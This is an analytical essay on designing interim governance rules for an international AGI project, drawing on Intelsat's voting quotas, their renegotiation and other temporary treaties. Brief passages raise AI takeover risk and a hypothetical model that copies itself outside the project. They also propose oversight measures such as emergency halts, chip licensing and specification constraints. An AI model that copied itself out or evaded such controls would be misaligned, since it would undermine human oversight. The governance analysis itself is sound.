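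The final bargain was close to this prediction. Representatives of 18 countries settled the terms in Washington in July, and the agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress created COMSAT. Fifteen countries signed, eleven of them with immediate legal effect, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

### How the votes worked

Each member had a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted some long-distance domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American share further. Under the agreement, quotas would change when members joined, left or declined to pay extra costs, but not when traffic changed.

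The United States started with 61.0% of the quotas, according to the list in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought gives 60.1%, which cannot be right. New members could together receive at most 17% of the quotas, and everyone else's would shrink in proportion. A share of 60.1% would then fall to 49.9%, below the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought itself reports. With 61.0%, the original quotas add up to exactly 100%, and the American minimum is 50.6%.

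| Members | Opening quota | Quota if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| Western Europe (15 states, including Vatican City) | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | 0% | 17.0% |

A governing committee tried to decide unanimously and, according to Forethought, usually did. Otherwise, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could win those votes alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more. These decisions included the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts and the prices users paid.

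At the start, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes. Even with all of them, the United States needed at least four more from Europe. Britain, with 8.4 votes, or France or Germany, with 6.1 each, could have supplied these alone, so Europe could block a decision only by staying almost completely united.

Even a united Europe could not hold up the first global system for long. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including the choice of satellite, launches and contracts for that system, the number of votes needed beyond those of the United States fell from 12.5 to 8.5, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan together held.

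New members weakened Europe's position further. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4% of the quotas, they and the three non-European allies together had 12.5 votes, so the United States could pass any important decision without Europe if all of them agreed. Expansion also reduced the American share, but it gave the United States more potential partners.

The formula still protected the allies. It required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so the United States could never pass an important decision alone. Under a fixed two-thirds rule like the one in MacAskill's draft treaty, it could do so if its share of the votes grew large enough.

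COMSAT managed the system under the committee's supervision and hired other companies to build the equipment. Any contract over $500,000 needed the committee's approval. When bids were similar in quality, price and timing, COMSAT was supposed to spread the work among the members roughly in proportion to their quotas. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties, as long as they used them for the joint system.

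The first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965, and the system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### Renegotiating the rules

The 1964 agreement required the committee to report on lasting arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and members would try to bring the new rules into force by 1 January 1970. The new rules had to protect existing investments, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and let all members help set general policy.

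The members faced no consequence for missing the 1970 target. The interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so a government that liked the interim rules lost nothing when the talks took longer.

The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the first conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Membership had by then grown to about 69 countries. The negotiations lasted 27 months, although the original head of the American delegation had thought a single meeting would be enough.

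Most of the other members wanted an international organisation to replace the one that the United States dominated and COMSAT ran. European governments also wanted the right to launch regional satellites, while the United States wanted a single worldwide system. Developing countries wanted more say over policy and contracts. Washburn remembered France as the most difficult negotiating partner, though it eventually signed.

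The first conference set up a committee to narrow down the competing proposals, and it met three times in 1969. Australia and Japan made the breakthrough at the second conference, in February and March 1970, by proposing a package of compromises. (Washburn dated it to May.) Both countries had entered the original talks as a counterweight to Europe, and neither was likely to dominate the new organisation, which may have made them acceptable to both sides. A working group spent the rest of 1970 turning their proposal into a treaty.

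A second, smaller package settled the remaining disputes in the spring of 1971. Governments began signing on 20 August, exactly seven years after the interim agreements opened for signature. Two thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the new rules took effect in February 1973, three years late.

### What the United States gave up

The new rules capped each member's share of the votes at 40%, no matter how much of the system it used or owned. The United States lost its guaranteed majority and, according to Washburn, its absolute veto. A new assembly gave each country one vote. Washburn recalled that amendments would need the support of roughly 80% of the countries, regardless of how much each had invested.

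COMSAT gradually lost its position as manager. It kept most of the work for six more years under a contract. After that, the organisation's own staff were to take over, but continue hiring COMSAT as far as practicable.

The two sides agreed that countries wanting their own regional satellite system had to consult Intelsat, whose members would assess whether the system would do the organisation significant economic harm. The members could only make a recommendation, which was a concession to Europe in 1971. But by the 1980s private American companies wanted to compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could let them do so even if the other members objected.

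### Why it accepted

In 1964 the United States gave up fairly little by promising to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe would bargain from a stronger position later in any case. The United States also cared most about the early decisions, and it got the synchronous satellites it wanted while it still held most of the votes. Forethought reports that American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible to make the most of their monopoly.

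It is harder to explain why the United States kept its promise, since the interim rules would have stayed in force if the talks had failed. Washburn thought COMSAT's managers saw the change as inevitable. More countries were joining every year, and their use of the system was growing faster than American use, so the American share would have fallen anyway. He also remembered that COMSAT's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

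Washburn was speaking fourteen years later about a deal he had helped negotiate, so he had some reason to make it sound sensible. But his explanation fits the circumstances. Members that felt cheated could have put more effort into rival systems or undersea cables, and an Intelsat with fewer customers would have been worth less to COMSAT.

The US government had to balance COMSAT's interests against the other things it wanted from Europe. In December 1970 COMSAT's president, trying to protect the company's business, wrote to the State Department with concerns about American rockets launching other countries' regional satellites. U. Alexis Johnson (1971), in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, replied that the US president had ordered talks with the Europeans about joining the American space programme.

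Intelsat prospered for some time under the new rules. It had 110 member countries by 1985, while Intersputnik, the rival system the Soviet Union launched in 1971, stayed small. Intelsat faced competition first from domestic and regional satellites and then from fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to support the organisation. Intelsat moved some of its activities into a separate company in 1997–98 (Lyall 1998, *Developments in International Telecommunications*), and its members privatised the rest in 2001.

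### How AGI differs from satellites

Forethought concedes four differences between satellites and AGI, but thinks that Intelsat is still a useful model and that some of the differences favour a joint project.

The stakes are much larger for AGI than they were for Intelsat. Forethought's 2025 report put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market, even without AGI, at over $600 billion. It argues that governments might reach agreement more easily if even a small share is worth a fortune. Yet the leading country would also have far more to lose by sharing. Early decisions would matter more too. Intelsat's members could launch a different type of satellite a few years later if the United States chose the wrong one, but if the United States used an early majority to shape an AI that then gave it a decisive advantage, a later, fairer vote might come too late.

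Military use nearly caused serious trouble even for Intelsat. In early 1964 the Defense Department was negotiating to share COMSAT's satellites, and one plan would have given the American military use of half the system. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part on those terms. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned him that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The armed forces instead built their own classified satellites.

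That solution would be much harder to copy with AGI, because the same model could design both medicines and cyberattacks. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted countries, or using AI to check that nobody adapts the project's models for military purposes.

Governments also had more control over satellites than they have over AI. The American government had developed much of the early technology and controlled the rockets. Many of the other signatories were government bodies, including Britain's Postmaster General and West Germany's federal post office, so they could do what they promised. Today, companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips and employ most of the leading researchers. A government that signed an AGI treaty would first have to get its own companies to comply.

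The last difference is that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI, above all for chips and the machines that make them. Forethought thinks this could win the allies better terms, though it might also slow the negotiations, since countries with more leverage can hold out longer.

But this dependence might not last as long as it did with satellites. Intelsat needed other countries as customers, and needed them more as the network grew, whereas an AGI project would need them mainly as suppliers. Once the United States had enough chips, it could run its AI for several years without those countries, and they would have lost much of their leverage by the time the renegotiation began.

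## What interim rules for AGI would have to contain, and whether they would end

Intelsat's members replaced their interim rules although nothing forced the United States to agree. The founders of an AGI coalition would also be promising to replace their interim rules, but with far more at stake. They would have to settle in advance when the interim period starts and ends, what the project may do during it, and what happens if the members cannot agree on permanent rules.

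### Why the rules would be temporary

Forethought argues for interim rules because designing a good world government for the period after AGI is very hard. People will probably do it much better after more thought and with help from AGI or superintelligence. Anyone who wrote permanent rules today would be guessing about an economy, an army and perhaps a population that do not exist yet.

Forethought, for example, would fix each country's share of the votes, because populations could grow very quickly after AGI, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take over. But if the shares never change, they may eventually bear little relation to each country's population. It makes sense to give fixed shares an end date, because shares that are tolerable for ten years might be indefensible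 after a hundred.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people cannot always leave the challenges of this period to future AI systems. Good AI advice in 2040 will be useless if the interim board has already made the important choices and nobody can reverse them. The negotiators would also need to trust the advice. If the United States had written most of the AI's specification, its partners might reasonably wonder whose interests the AI was serving.

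### When the clock starts

MacAskill's draft treaty deals with the end of the interim period in a single clause. Forethought gives the deadline for definitive arrangements as "not more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045", whichever is sooner. The members would have until 2035 if AGI arrives in 2030, but only two years if it arrives in 2043. If it has not arrived by 2045, they must write the lasting rules without AGI's help, which was the main reason for waiting. The fixed date is still useful because without it the interim period could last forever while experts argued about whether AGI existed.

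Five years is not long for negotiating a treaty, but it is a very long time in an intelligence explosion. An economy that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years.

His demanding definition of AGI could delay the deadline further. An AI that could do all of the project's research but no physical work would not count as AGI, yet it might set off an intelligence explosion and put the project far ahead of everyone else before the five years began. The founders could instead start the five years when AI first does most of the project's research. That would be difficult to measure, but the project's inspectors would need a similar test anyway to police outside models.

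The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951 to run those industries jointly, had a similar time limit. Under its *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, a transition period began when the members created their common market and ended five years after they created the one for coal. The date was easy to establish because the Community itself opened the market, but AGI will probably not arrive on a clear date.

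MacAskill's draft does not specify who appoints the expert committee for doubtful cases or how its members vote. Appointing them is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently choose them alone. The United States would usually benefit if the committee reached its finding late, because the interim rules favour it. Microsoft and OpenAI have already faced a similar problem. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, since some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether it had.

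Each of the nine founders could name one expert, and the clock would start as soon as any four of the experts agreed that AGI existed. The United States could then delay the finding only if five of the other eight experts sided with its own. The allies might start the clock too early, but an early negotiation would do much less damage than a late one.

### What happened to other temporary arrangements

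The most serious gap in MacAskill's clause is that it has no default rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. Governments have tried several such rules in earlier treaties.

#### The UN Charter

Many smaller countries objected in 1945 to giving the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto. John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, later acknowledged that the Charter needed a provision for its own review to win acceptance, according to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026). The article, which advocates a review, describes the provision as a promise to hold a conference within ten years.

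The founders wrote a weaker promise. Article 109, as printed in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, required only that the General Assembly put the proposal for a conference on the agenda of its tenth annual session, if no conference had taken place by then. A majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then call the conference.

In 1955 the US State Department wanted the UN to decide in principle to hold a conference to review its Charter, leaving the date and place open. It did not want the conference held in 1956, an election year. That November the General Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed despite a Soviet vote against, according to Ryan (2026) in *Reviewing the UN Charter*. As of 2026, the conference has not been held.

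A conference could not have abolished the veto by itself, because two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must ratify any change to the Charter. The permanent members do sometimes ratify changes they have opposed. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, with France and the Soviet Union against and Britain and the United States abstaining. All five permanent members ratified the change within two years. Ryan suggests that the large number of newly independent countries changed the permanent members' calculations, but points out that the enlargement left the veto untouched.

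The veto also became more important through use. It does not apply to procedural matters, and van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* finds that much depended on how members came to interpret that exception. Within a couple of years, the United States and the Soviet Union were both using the veto on matters other than war and peace, and the habit lasted. An AGI board would also form habits in its first months, such as which decisions it treats as major, and those who later negotiated the lasting rules would probably start from those habits.

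#### GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) became the basis of world trade rules without ever formally entering into force. According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, the GATT's drafters expected the charter of a new International Trade Organization to replace it soon. In October 1947 eight governments therefore agreed to apply it provisionally from the start of 1948. They could keep existing laws that conflicted with a large part of the agreement, and could leave on sixty days' notice.

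The US Congress would not approve the new organisation's charter, so the organisation was never created. The provisional arrangement, including its exemption for old laws, lasted until the end of 1995. In 1949 a working party let Brazil keep taxes that discriminated against foreign goods, because a Brazilian law of 1945 required them and GATT was only provisional. Forty years later, in a dispute over Norway's restrictions on imported apples and pears, a panel refused to extend the exemption beyond what its drafters had intended.

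GATT had no end date, its members found it useful, and those who disliked it could leave easily. Its members ended it only once they had negotiated a larger replacement, the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements also cover services and intellectual property. WTO material describes GATT until then as a "de facto international organization". The members terminated GATT a year after the WTO agreements took effect, so a country that preferred the old terms could not keep them.

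#### The Coal and Steel Community

The Coal and Steel Community ended on schedule. Its treaty took effect on 23 July 1952 for fifty years and expired on 23 July 2002 (Pappalardo, *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*). According to Pescatore (2002), in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification*, people at the outset regarded fifty years as almost an eternity.

The members started preparing in the early 1990s, and their task was easy. The Community's institutions had already merged with those of the other European Communities, and another treaty could take over its work. No powerful government stood to lose a privilege when the Community expired.

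#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any. Article X required the members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it did not give them the option of ending it then.

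In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the states without nuclear weapons received political commitments, including stronger reviews of the treaty and a 1996 deadline for completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has still not entered into force.

Forethought counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the agreements that have worked much better than the UN. The treaty may well have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is a discouraging precedent for smaller members of a coalition who hope to improve their position later. The non-nuclear states could hardly threaten to let the treaty collapse, because their neighbours might then have built nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear states would have kept theirs anyway.

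In none of these four cases did a deadline by itself take a privilege away from a powerful state.

### How the default affects the bargaining

Suppose control of an AGI project is worth 100 units, and the interim rules give 80 to the strongest member and 20 to the others. If those rules continue whenever talks fail, the strongest member can keep its 80 by refusing any deal that would give it less.

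Now suppose that the rules lapse if talks fail, leaving the strongest member with 50 units and the others with 20 between them. The remaining 30 are lost because the project no longer works properly. A deal would save those 30, and if the two sides split them equally, each gets 15 more than it would without a deal. The strongest member ends up with 65 and the others with 35.

| If the talks fail | Strongest member and others without a deal | Strongest member and others with a deal |
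|---|---|---|
| The old rules continue | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| The rules lapse, mainly hurting the strongest | 50 and 20 | 65 and 35 |
| The rules lapse, mainly hurting the others | 70 and 5 | 82.5 and 17.5 |
| The strongest takes the project by force | 90 and 10 | 90 and 10 |

When the gain is split equally, the outcome depends only on the difference between the two sides' fallback positions. A lapse therefore helps the smaller members only if the strongest member loses more from it than they do. If a lapse leaves them with 5 and the strongest member with 70, they end up worse off than if the old rules had continued.

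One danger for the coalition is that the treaty simply lapses. The ban on separate frontier training would then end, and the members might disagree about who owned the weights. The United States would have much more to fall back on than its allies, because it has its own data centres and AI companies.

A better default would take something away from the United States without starting a race. The founders could agree that the American share of the votes would drop automatically to 40% at the deadline, the cap that Intelsat's members eventually negotiated. Or they could let the project keep running its existing models but bar it from training or deploying stronger ones until the new rules took effect. This freeze would give every member a reason to settle. It would also let outside competitors catch up, so if China were close behind, the members would probably agree to waive it.

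An American president might accept a demanding default more easily than an immediate loss of votes, because a successor would probably be in office when the deadline came. But that successor might feel less bound by the promise.

None of these defaults helps if the strongest member can take 90 by itself, because it would refuse any deal that gave it less, whether the old rules continued or lapsed. The physical safeguards would have to reduce what it could gain by force, or the members would have to negotiate before it became that powerful.

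### Decisions that should wait

Forethought lists what MacAskill wants from an international project in roughly descending order of importance. Avoiding "locking in major decisions" comes last, with the qualification "where possible". If the interim rules are meant to leave the future open, this goal should probably rank higher.

The draft treaty's supermajority rule makes the members less likely to publish a model's weights by mistake, but no later conference could recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. The founders could forbid the release of the most capable models until the lasting rules were in force.

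They could do the same for claims to resources in space. The draft promises countries in good standing a fair share of newly valuable resources, and that promise would be hard to keep if the members had already divided them up. Creating large numbers of digital beings with rights might also have to wait, because later negotiators could not ethically delete them. Replacing soldiers and police with AI that answers to a single government might also have to wait, since that government might then ignore whatever the conference decided.

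Superintelligence is the hardest case. MacAskill wants the project to build it eventually, but his draft does not require the lasting rules to be agreed first. If the founders added that requirement, the United States would have a strong reason to finish the negotiations, because it could not get the project's most valuable product until they were done. As with a freeze, the drawback is that the members might have to choose between breaking their promise and letting a rival build superintelligence first.

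### Rules for emergencies

If engineers discovered that a model had copied itself to computers outside the project, the nine governments could not spend weeks discussing what to do. MacAskill's draft contains no emergency procedure, so only the United States, with its simple majority, could order a halt.

The founders could let any one of them briefly stop a training run, since the members can usually restart it, but require broad agreement for riskier emergency measures, such as deploying an untested model to repel a cyberattack. They would also need to limit the number of halts. If each of the nine founders could order one thirty-day halt a year, the project could stand idle for 270 days.

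The interim rules should not let an emergency postpone the final negotiation indefinitely. A war would be an obvious excuse for delay, which would benefit the government with the most votes. When GATT's members ended the original agreement, they sensibly allowed its termination to be postponed if something unforeseen happened, but by no more than one year.

### Who negotiates the lasting rules

The draft also leaves open who would negotiate the definitive arrangements. The nine founders could negotiate alone, or they could include the later members or even the countries in good standing, which will have given up frontier training without ever having a vote.

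Countries may have little influence at a conference if others have already written the text. Fifty countries signed the UN Charter after a two-month conference in San Francisco, but van der Merwe and Hadshar find that the United States and Britain had done most of the work beforehand. Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, began planning in 1939. A special subcommittee later met 45 times in nine months, and by the end of 1943 the American draft included a small council with a great-power veto, a general assembly, a secretariat and an international court.

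The four leading allies could also veto amendments from smaller countries. Private groups attended the conference, though the State Department had chosen ones that shared its general outlook. They won three modest changes, including a commission on human rights, but the governments ignored them on security and the veto.

A coalition's smaller members would therefore need to help draft the rules from the start, perhaps through a joint office with its own staff. They would also need access to the same AI as the Americans. If the American delegates could consult a superhuman negotiator while New Zealand's had last year's model, an equal vote would not give New Zealand equal influence.

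### Protecting investments without protecting votes

Members and companies will hesitate to pay for trillion-dollar training runs if a new treaty might take their shares away a few years later. The Coal and Steel Community faced a much smaller version of this problem, because some of its loans would outlast its treaty. The European Commission (2000) planned to keep enough in reserve to cover every outstanding loan that no member state had guaranteed. It expected to be managing about €1.6 billion when the treaty expired.

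The money passed to the European Community the next day, and the Commission managed it separately, with the income going to coal and steel research, according to Pappalardo. Twenty-four years later, the Council of the EU (2026) prepared further legislation connected with these arrangements.

An AGI treaty would have to separate members' financial rights from their votes. In MacAskill's draft, votes follow equity, so a promise that members could keep their shares on the same terms would also let the United States keep its majority. The founders could instead guarantee investors their part of the profits, or fair compensation, and leave the votes open to renegotiation. They would also have to name someone to hold the model weights between the old rules and the new ones, because an AGI has to follow somebody's instructions throughout that period. The Coal and Steel Community did not have this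 problem, since it could leave its money in an account overnight.

### Enforcing a promise to renegotiate

A duty to negotiate is hard to enforce because a government can attend every meeting and reject every proposal. If the United States did this, the other members could not outvote it to impose a penalty.

Penalties that take effect automatically would not need a vote. If the project's chips needed regular licences from the founders to keep running, the founders could agree to stop licensing chips for new training runs after the deadline unless the lasting rules were in force. This would work only if the United States could not bypass the licences.

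The founders could also write the deadline into the model specification, so that the AI would refuse to help train a stronger successor after that date without a new treaty. They would need to make this one of the constraints that only a supermajority can change. The AI would also have to judge whether a new treaty was valid, and would have to settle a constitutional dispute if two rival groups of governments each claimed to have adopted one.

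### A convention before the intelligence explosion

In a separate note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes negotiating much earlier than five years after AGI, at a convention that would begin when an intelligence explosion seemed close. A panel of leading experts would decide when the world had reached that point, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators.

The panel would have to act before AI posed a serious risk of takeover, and before one country became so much more powerful than the others that they could no longer make effective threats, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. In the bargaining example, the strongest member could not yet take 90 alone. But the panel should also wait until politicians could see that something extraordinary was about to happen, and until AI was good enough to help them think it through.

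The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month when that point was reached, and to host the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing weights. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because he doubts it would agree to anything else.

The delegates would draft several treaties. Some would deal with AI itself, including limits on further development and on who may have superintelligence. Others would cover new weapons, resources in space, deuterium in the oceans (a possible fuel for fusion power), the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers.

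MacAskill thinks a definite starting point would make it easier for politicians and campaigners to act, because AI progress is gradual and no particular day seems like the right one to stop. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to continue their work past the threshold unless the United States kept its promise.

#### Would the United States pause?

The country in the lead might prefer to press ahead and take everything. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and that political leaders have reason to fear an intelligence explosion personally, because they are at the top of their societies now and cannot be sure of staying there. He also thinks leaders act partly from ideology and might give up a small share of enormous gains.

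MacAskill expects the American lead to be much longer than a month, which would leave enough time for the pause. If the lead is about six months, as the MIRI researchers estimated, a one-month pause would use up a sixth of it. He concedes that even this short pause might be too long if the lead is only a few months.

The United States might also sign the treaties and ignore them once it was powerful enough. MacAskill answers that it might choose to comply anyway, and that the delegates could build in ways to enforce the agreements, such as requiring all further AI development to take place in an international project. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work. The convention's main advantage is its timing, because other countries would still have bargaining power when they asked for those guarantees.

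#### Is a month enough?

A month is very little time to draft so many treaties. The San Francisco conference took twice as long to finish one text that was nearly complete at the start, and Intelsat's members needed 27 months to replace their interim rules. MacAskill says the delegates could extend the convention, and that people who write national constitutions often do most of the work before they meet.

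Drafting in advance would save time, but the drafters would lose much of the benefit of waiting, because they would not yet have better AI or a clearer view of what was coming. A convention that depended on finished drafts would come close to immediate regulation, which MacAskill calls the most compelling alternative to his plan. The delegates could still use the month to test the drafts with AI help and settle the remaining disputes.

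The speed of progress matters too. If the explosion took only days or weeks, the delegates might arrive too late. MacAskill considers this very unlikely and suggests that governments could schedule the pause to start automatically. If it took many years, ordinary politics would probably be enough. He expects it to take several months or a few years.

A reader of the note suggested that there might be no intelligence explosion. Governments might then wait for a dramatic moment that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually. The experts could also make the opposite mistake and declare an explosion because some benchmark had been met, when progress was not accelerating. The draft treaty's fixed date of 2045 would at least ensure that negotiations on the coalition's own rules began even if the experts never declared an explosion.

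The same reader thought many leaders would regard the exercise as a waste of time, but that some might make larger concessions because they expected never to have to honour them. This is a reason to ask for those concessions early, while an intelligence explosion still seems unlikely to most governments. It also means some governments would be making promises they had never seriously planned to keep.

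## To whom the project would answer, and what would make it legitimate

A government that never seriously meant to keep a promise will probably keep it only if somebody can hold it to account. Voters in the member countries could do this to some extent, but most of the world's people live elsewhere and could not. They could reasonably ask what right a few governments had to build something that might rule everyone.

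### The right to rule, and answering for its use

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and if the people subject to the rules have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is pointless.

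People also call an institution legitimate when they only mean that the public accepts it. But a project with a very persuasive AI might gain the public's acceptance without deserving it, so high approval ratings after AGI would be weak evidence that the project had any right to rule.

Holding people in power accountable requires standards for them to meet, information about whether they have met them, and sanctions if they have not. An institution can have all of this and still answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, answers closely to its biggest donors. According to Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, senior officials who badly antagonise the American government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. That accountability does little for poor people whose homes are in the way of a dam. Intelsat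 for AGI would probably start out the same way, answering closely to its biggest funders but doing little for other people it affects.

Accountability also comes after the fact, as Grant and Keohane point out, although the prospect of punishment may deter people beforehand. Impeachment, for example, follows the offence, whereas a presidential veto stops a law before it takes effect. If the project's leaders used AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, there might be nobody left who could punish them. Overseers would therefore have to detect preparations for this, such as a secret training run, and the members would need vetoes as well as penalties.

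#### A standard for international bodies

Buchanan and Keohane want a standard of legitimacy less demanding than justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. They presume that a legitimate body needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It should also respect basic human rights, provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and do roughly what it claims. Outsiders should be able to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

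MacAskill's project would claim to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". If it mainly enriched its founders, it would fail at its stated purpose, even if every member government were satisfied.

This standard may be too low for an AGI project, however. Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for bodies like the World Trade Organization, which do not try to perform most government functions or claim a monopoly on force. A project that met the standard might have the right to build AGI under supervision, but it would need a much stronger justification for using AGI to govern people.

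### Could voters control it?

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, Dahl (1999) argues that they probably cannot. He saw them as systems in which officials bargain with one another, out of sight of the citizens they represent. A voter in Osaka, for example, helps elect a parliament, which chooses a prime minister, whose government would send a delegate to the project's board. The board would supervise a company, whose engineers would train the AI. With so many steps in between, her vote would have almost no effect on how the AI behaves.

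The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, quoted by Grant and Keohane, says that critics of the European Union compare it with an ideal democracy instead of a real one. Real democracies also leave many decisions to people whom nobody elected, such as judges and central bankers. This is a fair defence of most international bodies, but it would apply to an AGI project only while the members could still take their power back. A parliament can change the law that governs its central bank, and the bank cannot stop it, whereas an AGI project might become powerful enough to refuse such a change.

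#### Votes per country and votes per person

Together, the nine founders have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's 8.3 billion. About 420 million of them live outside the United States. The table compares three ways of dividing votes among the founders. The last column shows how many votes an American would have for every one held by an average citizen of the other eight founders.

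| Voting rule | United States | Other eight founders | Votes per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 45% | 55% | 1 |
| One country, one vote | 11% | 89% | 0.15 |
| MacAskill's shares | 78% | 22% | 4.3 |

Forethought rejects giving each country one vote, partly because small countries would get so much power that it would be very undemocratic. It estimates that about 100 countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That estimate looks too high, since only about 60 members of the United Nations have fewer than 3.4 million people, a hundredth of the American population. But the objection is sound, because even among the nine founders, a New Zealander would have 64 times the voting power of an American.

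MacAskill's shares are also undemocratic, but they favor the United States rather than the small countries. Votes in proportion to population would give the United States the largest share but not a majority, and he justifies giving it a majority on grounds of feasibility. His rule that six of the nine founders must agree to major decisions restores some of the small countries' advantage. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada could together block a decision, although they have only 12% of the founders' combined population. Letting them block decisions is easier to defend than letting them make decisions, because a block leaves things as they are.

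#### When populations can grow at will

Forethought favours fixed votes because a country could otherwise gain power by outgrowing the others. If the Dutch population of 18 million doubled every year, it would outnumber the other founders combined within six years. A country that could copy digital citizens might outgrow the others much faster.

But if votes were fixed and the number of Dutch citizens doubled every year for ten years, there would be more than a thousand for each one today, sharing the same few votes. Something similar happened more slowly in England. Until 1832, Old Sarum sent two members to the House of Commons although almost nobody lived there, while the growing city of Manchester had no members of its own.

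Scheduled reviews do not solve this if the countries that gain from the old weights can block new ones. The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' quotas at least every five years, but China still has about 6% of the votes, roughly the same as Japan, whose economy is about a quarter as large. Changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the United States, with over 16%, can block any change.

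The founders could avoid that problem with a formula that adjusts the weights automatically every ten years and limits how much any country can gain. If no country's share could grow by more than a tenth each time, for example from 10% of the votes to 11%, countries would have little reason to race to increase their populations. The EU already makes yearly updates to the population figures it uses for Council votes. A coalition would also have to decide whether a million identical copies of a digital citizen counted as one voter or a million.

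### How citizens could keep watch on the project

Grant and Keohane identify seven kinds of accountability in world politics, and AGI could weaken several of them. One is control over money, which helped the English parliament gain power over the king in the seventeenth century. A project that earned trillions of dollars by selling AI would no longer need parliaments to fund it. Customers can punish a company by buying from someone else, but not if it has a monopoly. The project would also have no competitors to expose its mistakes. The founders would therefore have to set up other forms of oversight while the project still needed their money.

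#### Parliaments

Parliaments would normally ratify the treaty once, before anybody knew much about AGI. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that governments could make consent continuous by reaffirming a treaty at intervals. The United States has a similar arrangement for the WTO, under a 1994 law that lets Congress vote every five years on whether to withdraw its approval. The House voted to stay by 363 to 56 in 2000 and 338 to 86 in 2005.

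Congress's votes on whether to stay in the WTO made supporters defend it in public, but Congress could only accept it as it was or leave. A small member of an AGI coalition would have an even worse choice, since the project would probably continue without it. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that consent means much when a state would lose so much by refusing.

Denmark's parliament has more influence over everyday decisions in the EU. Before important negotiations, ministers must present their position to its European Affairs Committee, and they cannot go ahead if a majority objects. This controls Danish ministers quite effectively, though other countries can still outvote them. Parliaments in the coalition could require the same of their delegates before votes on the model specification, and recall any who ignored their instructions. In an emergency, delegates would need more freedom and would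 have to justify their decisions afterwards.

#### A court

The EU's Court of Justice shows that a court can restrain governments. In 2021 it fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying an order to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. The court would have had much less power over Poland if Poland had not wanted anything from the EU.

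In 2005, Grant and Keohane described the WTO as the main exception to the rule that powerful states do not let others supervise them. The exception did not last. The WTO needs every member's agreement to appoint appeal judges, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals.

An AGI court would need judges who stayed in office until they were replaced, and an appointment process that no single government could block. It could then settle whether a decision was major, or whether an American delegate had broken the rules on military use. It would still depend on the members to carry out its rulings.

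#### Inspectors and auditors

In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared and missed a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. In 1992 its inspectors did better in North Korea, where laboratory tests suggested that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused their request for further inspections and tested a bomb in 2006.

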